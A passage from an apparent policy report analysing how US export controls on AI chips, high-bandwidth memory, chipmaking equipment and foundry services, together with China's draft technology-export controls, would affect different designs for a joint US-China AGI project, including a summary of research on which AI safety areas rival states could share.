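The licence requirements that BIS introduced in 2022 and revised in 2023 for much of the technology behind AI chips do not apply to deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Under those rules, an American company could employ a Chinese engineer on an AI chip in California without a licence, but would need one to send the chip's design files to the engineer's former university in Beijing. Older national security controls on chip technology do cover deemed exports. So does 3E905, a control that BIS added in September 2024 for know-how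 about gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, though it makes an allowance for people whom companies already employed. A project's lawyers would also have to check how the November 2026 rule, which rewrote neighbouring requirements, affects the exception for deemed exports.

The restriction on "US persons" applies to US citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence to ship or service foreign-made items not subject to the EAR, or to help others do so, if they know the items are for making advanced-node chips in China. An American technician who repaired a Japanese etching machine in an advanced Shanghai fab could need a licence. In October 2022 the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what the new rule meant.

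In 2023, BIS narrowed its restriction on US persons to exempt individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of their employer. The rule has always concerned chipmaking, so an American who writes training code with Chinese colleagues does not need a licence under it.

### Four kinds of know-how

| What members would share | Control number | Whether the exclusions help |
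|---|---|---|
| Training methods and code | None specific to AI training | Yes for published methods, no for the project's secrets |
| Data-centre engineering | 4E001 for making listed servers and for some information on their use | Yes for published manuals and designs |
| Chip design and manufacturing data | 3E001, and 3E905 for gate-all-around transistors | Rarely, because companies keep the valuable part secret |
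| Safety and verification methods | Usually none, but 3E001 if a method reveals how a controlled chip works | Often, because researchers publish much of this work |

**Training methods** include choosing and ordering the data, setting the rewards a model learns from, and restarting a run after chips fail. The deleted number 4E091 covered the weights that training produces, not these methods. An American laboratory can therefore usually explain them to a Chinese colleague without a licence, though it would need one for many organisations on the Entity List. The laboratory's own confidentiality agreements would probably be a bigger obstacle. BIS could control training methods, but enforcement would be difficult because engineers remember the methods and often change employers.

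**Data-centre engineering** includes electricity and cooling, which any large computing company understands, but connecting tens of thousands of chips so that they rarely wait for one another is harder. BIS treats information about a listed server as "use" technology under 4E001 only if it covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together, so an ordinary installation guide does not qualify. The remote-access control also covers associated technology, so a project that needed a licence under it should list the technical documents as well as the hardware in its application.

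BIS guards **chip design and manufacturing data** most closely. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, each with its own temperatures, gases and timings, and a fab with the right machines can still spend years getting most of its chips to work. Even know-how without a specific control number needs a licence if the sender knows it is for producing chips at an advanced-node fab in China. The case-by-case review of January 2026 covers only finished goods, so BIS would still presume denial if Nvidia applied to send the H200's design to a Chinese company.

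People who train models do not need this data. They need to know how much memory a chip has, how fast it can exchange data with neighbouring chips and which instructions it accepts. Chip companies publish most of that information for their customers.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Governments would most likely share safety and verification methods first, since they can exchange them without agreeing to build anything together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether cooperation in four areas of such work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a hostile partner do damage. It judges verification mechanisms and shared protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. It does not compare the benefits or advise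 against working on the two harder areas.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a threshold at which a model poses too much risk. Writing them reveals little, because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use standards bodies to favour their own products.

Verification means confirming an existing claim, such as how much computation a training run used. This need not reveal anything new about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its equipment and security. A partner could also hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. The paper suggests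 developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Shared infrastructure ranks lower because a cluster or software package built for safety research can usually support other research too, and a partner could tamper with it. Evaluations are sensitive because testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance to learn how dangerous it could be, and those techniques can improve a rival's models. The paper gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a trick for getting better answers and is now part of how some reasoning models work. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks can also reveal which weaknesses the testers worry about.

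This ranking only partly matches export law. Protocols and most evaluations involve no control number. Verification, one of the two easier areas, can fall under 3E001, since building a check into a chip may take deep knowledge of the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed devices do not require such knowledge because they do not depend on the chip's specification. They also argue that working together from as low a level as possible would help both sides trust the result. If American engineers alone built the part that touches the chip, China would have to rely on a mechanism it could not fully inspect.

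In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A verification device that is separate from the chip might likewise be shared without revealing anything about the chip.

The paper does not assess joint work on making models more capable, which is what an AGI project would mostly do. If American laboratories started out ahead, such work would help China more than the United States, and no export control would prevent that. The two countries already exchange a good deal, since American and Chinese scientists write more AI research together than scientists from any other pair of countries.

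### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The 23 on AI concern large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

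According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a model is restricted if it meets any one of several conditions, such as being trained with at least 10^26 operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranking among the world's ten most capable. The computation threshold is the one BIS had used in 4E091. Agents can also be restricted, for example if 60 or more can work together on a task to a set standard. A joint project's main model would easily exceed these thresholds, and so might the best models that Chinese laboratories could bring to it.

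Exporters need a licence for restricted items. The draft bans some exports outright, so a Chinese member could not contribute them. These include models trained on what China classes as core national data and powerful agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work.

**Exemptions.** The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong gives the example of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which is above the parameter threshold but exempt in its open version. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold but is not exempt, because it is closed. For restricted technology, Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the ministry plans near-immediate automatic licences in several situations, including joint research that uses foreign resources. That sounds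 very much like the outside-China design, but it is unclear whether officials would apply it to a project that foreign governments mostly own.

Whether a Chinese model needs an export licence also depends on where it runs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners may use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without an export taking place, but that installing it on servers abroad counts as an export. A Chinese laboratory would therefore need no Chinese licence to answer the project's queries from Beijing, but it would need one to copy a closed model to the project's computers in Canada.

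**Interim registration.** Until the revised list takes effect, Chinese exporters must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. The rule covers transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and giving a foreigner control of its owner. Exporters must report the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The announcement does not make registration subject to approval. Under Forethought's plan, the project would own the intellectual property, so Chinese laboratories that transferred existing methods to it would have to register.

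China has already acted against a transfer of this kind. The start-up Manus, which made a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the sale, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. China could respond the same way to a project that tried to get Chinese expertise by buying a company.

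Beijing also limits the movement of people. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that some staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad, and that officials choose them by their importance to national priorities rather than by job title. The scientists an overseas project would most want are therefore the least free to join it on site. If they logged in from China instead, American rules on remote access would matter more.

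Chinese restrictions would not be an obstacle for long if the Chinese government were a member of the project, since it could license what it had agreed to share. But it could also slow or stop its laboratories' contributions without leaving, much as BIS could revoke a licence.

### Which know-how each design would need

| Design | What Chinese members need to learn | US licences | Chinese licences under the draft |
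|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Agreed results | Usually none | Only for restricted methods that are not public |
| Outside-China | Training methods and how to use the cluster | Usually none | Probably automatic, plus travel approval for some staff |
| Sites-in-China | The same, and how to run and maintain the servers | For any controlled server documents, alongside the hardware | As above, for restricted technology that leaves China |
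| Pooled-industry | The same, and how to make or package chips | 3E001 or 3E905, with work by US persons also at issue | As above, and for some chip-design methods |

These entries assume that no Chinese participant is on the Entity List.

Export controls can keep blocking chip design and process data in every project design except pooled industry. A site in Shanghai needs to know how to install servers but not how to make chips, because it can return broken servers to the supplier. In the pooled-industry design, the data that Chinese companies need depends on the manufacturing steps they take on. China may also supply know-how in that design. Its draft export-control list includes design methods for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The parts of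 these chips sit side by side on a shared base, as in the H200, or on top of one another.

Custom chips would make this boundary hardest to maintain. Several AI companies design processors to suit their own models, and an AGI project might want to do the same. Its chip designers would need to know about the models, but most of its model researchers would need only a description of what the chip can do. 3E001 could therefore stay in force if the project kept Chinese staff off the chip team, though this would slow the work somewhat and lose some goodwill.

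China might still ask for design data so that it could check the chips for hidden controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. A project with Chinese sites could face the same concern about every imported server. Independent tests of the finished chips would only partly resolve it, but full design files would give China much of the technology that 3E001 is meant to keep from it.

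## High-bandwidth memory

Whether a project with data centres in China could do without imported AI chips depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Chinese chipmakers can get. The US control on HBM mostly affects companies that assemble AI chips in China.

### Why AI chips stall without it

Ordinary memory connects to a processor through relatively few wires on a circuit board. HBM stacks instead share an interposer with the processor die. The interposer is usually a slab of silicon with copper wiring dense enough for thousands of short connections between them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell joins two processor dies and eight HBM stacks this way.

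A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 100 gigabytes and fits on one H200. The chip has to read all the weights to produce each token of an answer, and at 4.8 terabytes a second it can do that 48 times a second. The arithmetic for each token takes about 200 billion operations, so the processor could handle nearly 10,000 tokens a second. Operators narrow this gap by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. But a chip with a third of the memory speed would still give each user a third as many tokens per second, however fast its processor was.

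Training does more arithmetic for each byte it reads than running a finished model does, so slow memory hurts it less. But training needs memory to store a large volume of intermediate results, which running the model does not require.

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of global HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026).

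### What the control covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created control number 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, and exporters had to comply from December 31. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), BIS wrote that it imposed the control because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM and it wanted to slow China's efforts to make such chips itself.

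The control covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" (the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Each of the H200's six stacks supplies about 800 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7. BIS based the threshold on density rather than bandwidth alone so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. All HBM in production exceeded the threshold when BIS set it.

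Memory already packaged with a processor is not classified under 3A090.c if the package's main function is processing. BIS judges the finished chip by its TPP and performance density instead. A Chinese company with a licence for an H200 therefore needs no second licence for the memory inside it.

As with finished chips, the licence requirement depends on ownership as well as destination, so a Chinese chip designer cannot avoid it by having the memory stacks delivered to a packaging firm in Malaysia. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule extends the control to memory made in South Korea. BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned buyers but presumes approval for a buyer in China with no Chinese parent.

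A narrow licence exception lets American and allied companies send HBM to packaging sites, including sites in China. It covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, less than half that of the H200's memory, and generally excludes packaging it into chips that 3A090 controls. It would be of no use for making AI chips for a joint project.

Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover HBM. This makes little practical difference, because data centres buy memory inside finished chips, which the rule does cover.

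### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei's Ascend series accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that the 2026 chips will together have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or the same number of H200s. If other Chinese chipmakers supply the remaining fifth, the national total is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s.

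Huawei's new Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for the H200, so it counts as about half an H200. The older 910C counts as about four-fifths. The 950's TPP is about 8,000, well above the 3A090.a threshold. The 950 has two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses slower memory that is probably not HBM, and the 950DT, planned for the end of 2026, uses HBM.

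| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

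The split between chips comes from Epoch AI, which considers the smuggling figures highly speculative. The total is better supported because it matches Huawei's expectations as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

The Council on Foreign Relations earlier estimated that Huawei's chips would provide about 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, close to Epoch AI's figure of just under 4 per cent. The Council used a higher count of two million Huawei chips, which it called very aggressive. It also called 800,000 chips in 2025 very aggressive, at twice the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. Outside estimates of Chinese production can evidently be too low, although an error of that size would barely change the comparison with Nvidia.

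Rated computing power also overstates how well the Ascend works in practice. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese laboratories now use domestic chips more, but Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

### Whether memory or processors set the limit

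For now, memory is a tighter limit than foundry capacity. In 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that China's leading foundry, SMIC, would soon have enough capacity for Huawei, which would need at most 20,000 wafers a month out of an advanced capacity of about 60,000 in 2026.

Some arithmetic supports this. If all 1.5 million chips were Ascend 950s, they would need 3 million processor dies, two for each chip. At 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, SMIC would need only 13 good dies from each wafer, which has room for about 140. Processors are still not plentiful, though. Huawei made the dies in the 950 much smaller than those in the 910C, probably because too many of SMIC's large dies are defective.

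Chinese companies relied on foreign memory in 2025, having stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks before the December 2024 control took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on what Chinese companies can make.

CXMT is the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory. By August 2026 it had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in the H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, Reuters reported that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's output was usable, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and that CXMT planned limited production within two months. Popa writes that one of Reuters' sources said the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

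Small defect rates compound when memory chips are stacked. If a stack has eight layers and each is added correctly 96 per cent of the time, about 72 per cent of stacks work. At 85 per cent a layer, only 27 per cent do. These numbers are illustrative, since some losses happen before stacking, but they show how modest gains at each step could quickly improve CXMT's yield.

Sources disagree on how much Chinese HBM reached Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic memory assumes that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, were already supplying it in volume. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If Downing is right, some of the chips behind the 120,000 H200 equivalents in that row either do not exist yet or contain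 memory from elsewhere.

The shortage should ease by 2028, when Epoch AI expects that Huawei could make about 1 million H200 equivalents a year with Chinese memory alone, about eight times the 2026 figure. By then the weaker performance of each chip will hold Huawei back more than it does now. Faster growth would depend partly on the machines for making memory, which are under separate controls.

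### Running the project on Chinese-made chips

A project that buys or rents finished chips doesn't import memory separately, so the HBM control can stay fully in force in the outside-China design and for Chinese sites that use licensed H200s. It would be an obstacle only if the Chinese sites ran on Chinese-made chips.

How much the limit on high-bandwidth memory matters depends on the Chinese sites' share of the work. To do a fifth of the 10^27-operation training run described earlier, they would need about 130,000 Ascend 950DTs in place of about 65,000 H200s. That is more than half of the chips with Chinese memory in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, but a small part of what Huawei might make in 2028. To do half of the run, they would need the equivalent of 163,000 H200s, which is more than the whole 2026 supply of chips with Chinese memory. They would have to use chips with stockpiled or smuggled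 memory, or wait for the supply to grow.

These figures are based on the assumption that Ascend chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as the H200s did in the example. At 20 per cent, the project would need twice as many. It would also have to take them from Chinese companies that are already short of chips. The Chinese government could order this, but doing so would slow AI development elsewhere in the country.

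US export controls would affect the project even if it imported nothing. In May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been developed or produced in breach of those controls, and that anyone who used them without authorisation risked penalties. The same probably applies to the Ascend 950. American members could hardly work on a cluster of Ascend chips until BIS authorised it, so the project would need that authorisation as well as any relaxation of the memory controls.

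Importing HBM for Huawei would be a poor substitute for importing finished chips. Matching the computing power of 163,000 H200s would take about 320,000 new Ascend 950DTs. Each uses four stacks of HBM, with at least 96 gigabytes in total, so the project would need about 1.3 million stacks holding 31 million gigabytes. At $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI uses as a conservative price, this would cost about $460 million. The same amount of memory would equip about 220,000 H200s, which together have a third more computing power than the Ascends. HBM is scarce worldwide, so this difference would matter to the project.

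BIS would also find it easier to license the H200s, which it already reviews case by case, than HBM for Chinese companies, which it presumes it will deny. Licensing the H200s would help China's chip industry less, because Chinese manufacturers would get no practice at packaging.

If members of the pooled-industry design package AI chips in China, they would need either Chinese HBM or a licence for foreign HBM. Under the 2024 rule, a jointly owned packaging company could expect approval if it had no Chinese parent, and a Chinese-owned one could expect refusal. But BIS would have other grounds to object if the jointly owned company mounted the memory beside processors from SMIC, which is on the Entity List.

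### If Chinese members bring their own computers

A project might ask each member to contribute computing power, in which case China's contribution would seem to depend on imported memory. In the exchange design, as with finished chips, more memory would improve the Chinese side's models, but the exchange could go ahead without it.

China could contribute chips it already has, buy licensed H200s or pay for computers elsewhere, none of which involves importing memory separately from processors. The objection holds only if the Chinese sites need more computing power than Chinese memory can support and cannot use foreign processors. If BIS refused to license finished chips, the project would need the US to relax at least one of the chip and memory controls, and relaxing the chip control would be more efficient. If Beijing ruled out foreign processors, perhaps because it feared hidden controls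 in them, the project would need imported memory only because of a policy Beijing could change.

China may ask for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) anyway. Wccftech, a technology news site, reported that Beijing was pushing for looser restrictions on it. Unlike an H200, imported HBM would support Chinese processors and reduce China's dependence on Nvidia, so Beijing might value it more than the project's engineers would.

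If the other members agreed, they could adopt a safeguard from the existing licence exception. The exception requires an exporter that gets its chips back from an outside packaging site to count the HBM units it sent and the units in the finished chips, and to resolve any discrepancy above 1 per cent or report it to BIS. A project licence could require the same count for every stack that entered China. Packaging firms spoil some chips, so inspectors would also have to count the scrap. They could then confirm that the memory had gone into the project's chips, though those chips would remain in China.

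## Chipmaking equipment and foundry services

The United States restricts Chinese companies' access to both chipmaking equipment and foreign factories that could make advanced chips from their designs. With better equipment, Chinese factories could make processors and memory for a joint project's Chinese sites, so the project would have less reason to ask for imports. Paying a foreign factory lets a Chinese company get advanced chips without owning any equipment.

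### The machines that matter

Each step that a fab repeats to build up a chip has its own machines.

| Step | What the machine does | Leading makers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays down a film, sometimes only a few atoms thick | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Near what advanced chips need |
| Lithography | Prints the layer's pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Far behind |
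| Etching | Cuts the printed pattern into the film | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Near what advanced chips need |
| Inspection | Measures the result and finds defects | KLA (US) | Limited |

The judgement on deposition and etching comes from ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter analysis of a bill in Congress. According to the analysis, Chinese machines may also be slower, and China could not quickly make enough of them to replace its Japanese ones.

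Lithography is the tightest point because the wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the machine can print. Engineers estimate the finest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, as

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in a well-run fab. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35, a technique called immersion lithography. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an aperture of 0.33.

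Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

The densest wiring in a "7-nanometre" chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, which an EUV machine can print in one exposure but an immersion machine cannot. A fab without EUV has to split the pattern over several exposures, with extra deposition and etching each time. The extra steps slow production, and a misalignment of a few nanometres between exposures can ruin the chip. SMIC makes Huawei's processors this way, which helps explain the defects in its large dies.

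Only ASML sells EUV machines. Each one produces light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. It steers the light with mirrors in a vacuum, because air and glass would absorb it. ASML and Nikon are the only established suppliers of immersion machines.

### What the equipment rules deny

In October 2022 BIS put certain deposition machines on the control list. It also required a licence for anything subject to the EAR that an exporter knew was for making advanced-node chips in China. A pump or valve that was not on the control list could therefore need a licence because of the factory it was going to.

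The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) lists which chips count as advanced-node. Logic chips, which do arithmetic, count if they are made with a 16/14-nanometre or smaller process or have transistors that are not flat. Flash storage counts if it has at least 128 layers, and working memory counts if each cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres.

BIS widened the list a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), adding more etching and deposition machines and some immersion machines. It chose the immersion machines by overlay, meaning how accurately a machine lines up one exposure with the last, because repeated exposures work only if they line up accurately. BIS also claimed authority over foreign-made immersion machines of this kind with any American content, if they were going to an advanced fab and the exporting country did not control them.

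The third round, in December 2024, added eight control numbers and revised eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The round also brought more machines made outside the United States under the EAR, through foreign direct product rules for equipment going to China and for named Chinese fabs. But BIS exempted shipments from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea is not among them, so a Korean toolmaker can need an American licence where ASML needs only a Dutch one.

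The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. It has required licences for the more advanced immersion machines since September 2023 and for two older models since September 2024. Japan has controlled 23 categories of equipment since July 2023, including lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

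These rules allow a large trade in chipmaking equipment. China still provides about 20 per cent of ASML's net sales (葉 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Chinese fabs can buy foreign machines for making older kinds of chip, and some of those machines can also do part of the work of making advanced ones.

### Repairs and spare parts

Lithography machines need ongoing maintenance. An immersion machine's laser, for example, wears out and needs replacing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns.

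American controls bar KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing advanced fabs in China, but ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there. The American controls therefore leave a gap in lithography, where China has the fewest alternatives.

Experts disagree about what would happen if foreign servicing stopped. Some told ChinaTalk that the machines would all be unusable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the field engineers are Chinese, were hired in China and would stay if their employers left. Getting parts would be harder. Beijing RSLaser might replace some light sources and unauthorised dealers might supply other parts, but nobody seems to know how much of the need they could meet. According to the newsletter, advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years if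 ASML's machines failed.

Controls on chipmaking equipment matter even to a project that never buys any. Chinese sites without imported processors would fall back on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the fabs that make those chips depend on foreign servicing.

### The MATCH Act

BIS has made no substantive change to the equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk. Congress may act instead through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill was before both chambers by April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

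The act would write the existing controls into law, so that no president could lift them alone. It would also give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American rules on sales and servicing, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' machines.

The bill went further as introduced. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes a ban on selling immersion lithography machines anywhere in China, even for older chips. The ban also covered cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The House bill covered every fab run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. ChinaTalk, writing after the committee vote, lists only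 SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and any other Chinese fab that makes advanced-node chips. The final list could still change.

Congressional leaders want to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill before the year-end recess, 葉 reported on 5 December. Two days earlier, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed to attach three chip-export bills, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The MATCH Act appears to be one of the three. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would now bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

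If the MATCH Act passes, a licence for machines in a joint factory might need approval from Congress as well as the President. According to ChinaTalk, an administration could probably find some leeway in enforcing the act, but a Chinese negotiator would be unwise to rely on that.

### Foundry services

When a foreign foundry makes a Chinese company's design, China gets the use of machines that it cannot buy.

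A foundry knows a chip's layout and the customer's name, but it can't reliably tell from them who will end up with the chips. In the best-known case, the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor in October 2024, even though Huawei was on the Entity List and could not order from TSMC. The die matched a design that TSMC had been making for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

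BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on an advanced process, BIS now presumes that it is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a and needs a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved or authorised.
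- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests to what it can do.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and does the same.

The last two routes depend on a chip's transistor count. The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) gives the basic limit as 30 billion, and Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion. Small designers without BIS approval relied on these routes to get ordinary chips out of the factory quickly. Of the 24 packaging companies on the approved list, six are South Korean.

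The November 2026 rule, which also restricted remote access, closed both transistor-counting routes to designers if they or their ultimate parents are in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, or country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. That leaves them only the route for approved and authorised designers. In April, BIS had extended the deadline for applying for approval to 31 December 2026, and an applicant may count as authorised for 180 days.

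According to ETNews, the change targets a workaround in which Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split an AI processor into pieces that each fell below the limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. BIS says the change gives the American government oversight of companies that try to use advanced production capacity in third countries. The change also burdens honest designers, because a Chinese company that wants an advanced chip for a car now faces the presumption that the chip is an AI chip for a data centre.

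The change would not stop a joint project from using a foundry. If the project designed its own training processor, had TSMC make it and installed it in Canada, 3A090.a would cover the chip however its transistors were counted, so the routes the change removed would not have helped. As with an H200, the licence would depend on where the chips were going and whether the project had a Chinese parent. The change might affect the project's smaller chips, such as those that connect its servers. If the members chose Singapore for the headquarters, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for their consortium, those chips would need an approved designer or a licence.

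If a Chinese member wanted TSMC to make an AI processor it had designed, for sites in China, BIS would presume denial of the license. The more lenient review for H200-class chips would not help, because BIS limits how many of a chip can be exported based on its American sales, and a Chinese design would probably have none. But the project would not need the Chinese design, because the same foundry capacity could make H200s, which BIS already reviews case by case and Chinese engineers know how to use.

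### Why training a model does not take a chip factory

The case for leaving the equipment controls in place rests on three premises, and they are not equally strong.

**A project consumes chips, not machines.** This holds for all the designs except the pooled one, and the quantities show how little factory time is involved. The H200's processor die measures about 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about 63. If two-thirds of them work, each wafer yields 42. The training run of 10^27 operations described earlier needs 325,000 H200s, and

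325,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 7,700 wafers.

TSMC planned its first factory in Arizona for 20,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the processors for the whole run would use about 12 days of output, although each wafer takes around three months to process. The run also needs memory and packaging, but neither requires a leading-edge lithography machine in China.

**Chipmaking machines take years to install and tune before they produce chips.** TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and held a ceremony for the first machines in December 2022. In 2023 it warned of a delay because it could not find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. High-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement, even though TSMC was already making the same kind of chip in Taiwan. TSMC moved faster in Kumamoto, Japan,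 where it and its partners took about two years and eight months from the start of construction to volume production, but that factory makes older kinds of chip.

A project that ordered a factory in China in early 2027 could therefore expect chips between late 2029 and the middle of 2031, if the machines arrived on time. SMIC would also start behind TSMC, because it has never run EUV machines in production.

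Developing its own machines would be no quicker for China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the work thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China is closer to making its own immersion machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company.

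The time-lag argument is much weaker for a fab that already works. SMIC has buildings, staff and a process for 7-nanometre chips, so extra immersion machines might raise its output in a year or so. Spare parts such as a new laser can bring an idle machine back within days, so the argument would hardly apply if China asked for relief on servicing instead of new machines.

**The manufacturing capacity would outlast the project and could be used for any purpose.** A factory with the planned output of TSMC's first Arizona site could make about 10 million H200-sized dies a year. The project's 325,000 would be 3 per cent of the first year's production, and the owner could use the rest for phones, missiles or a rival AGI programme if enough memory were available. Lithography machines often run for 20 years or more. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty treats machines more strictly than chips for the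 same reason.

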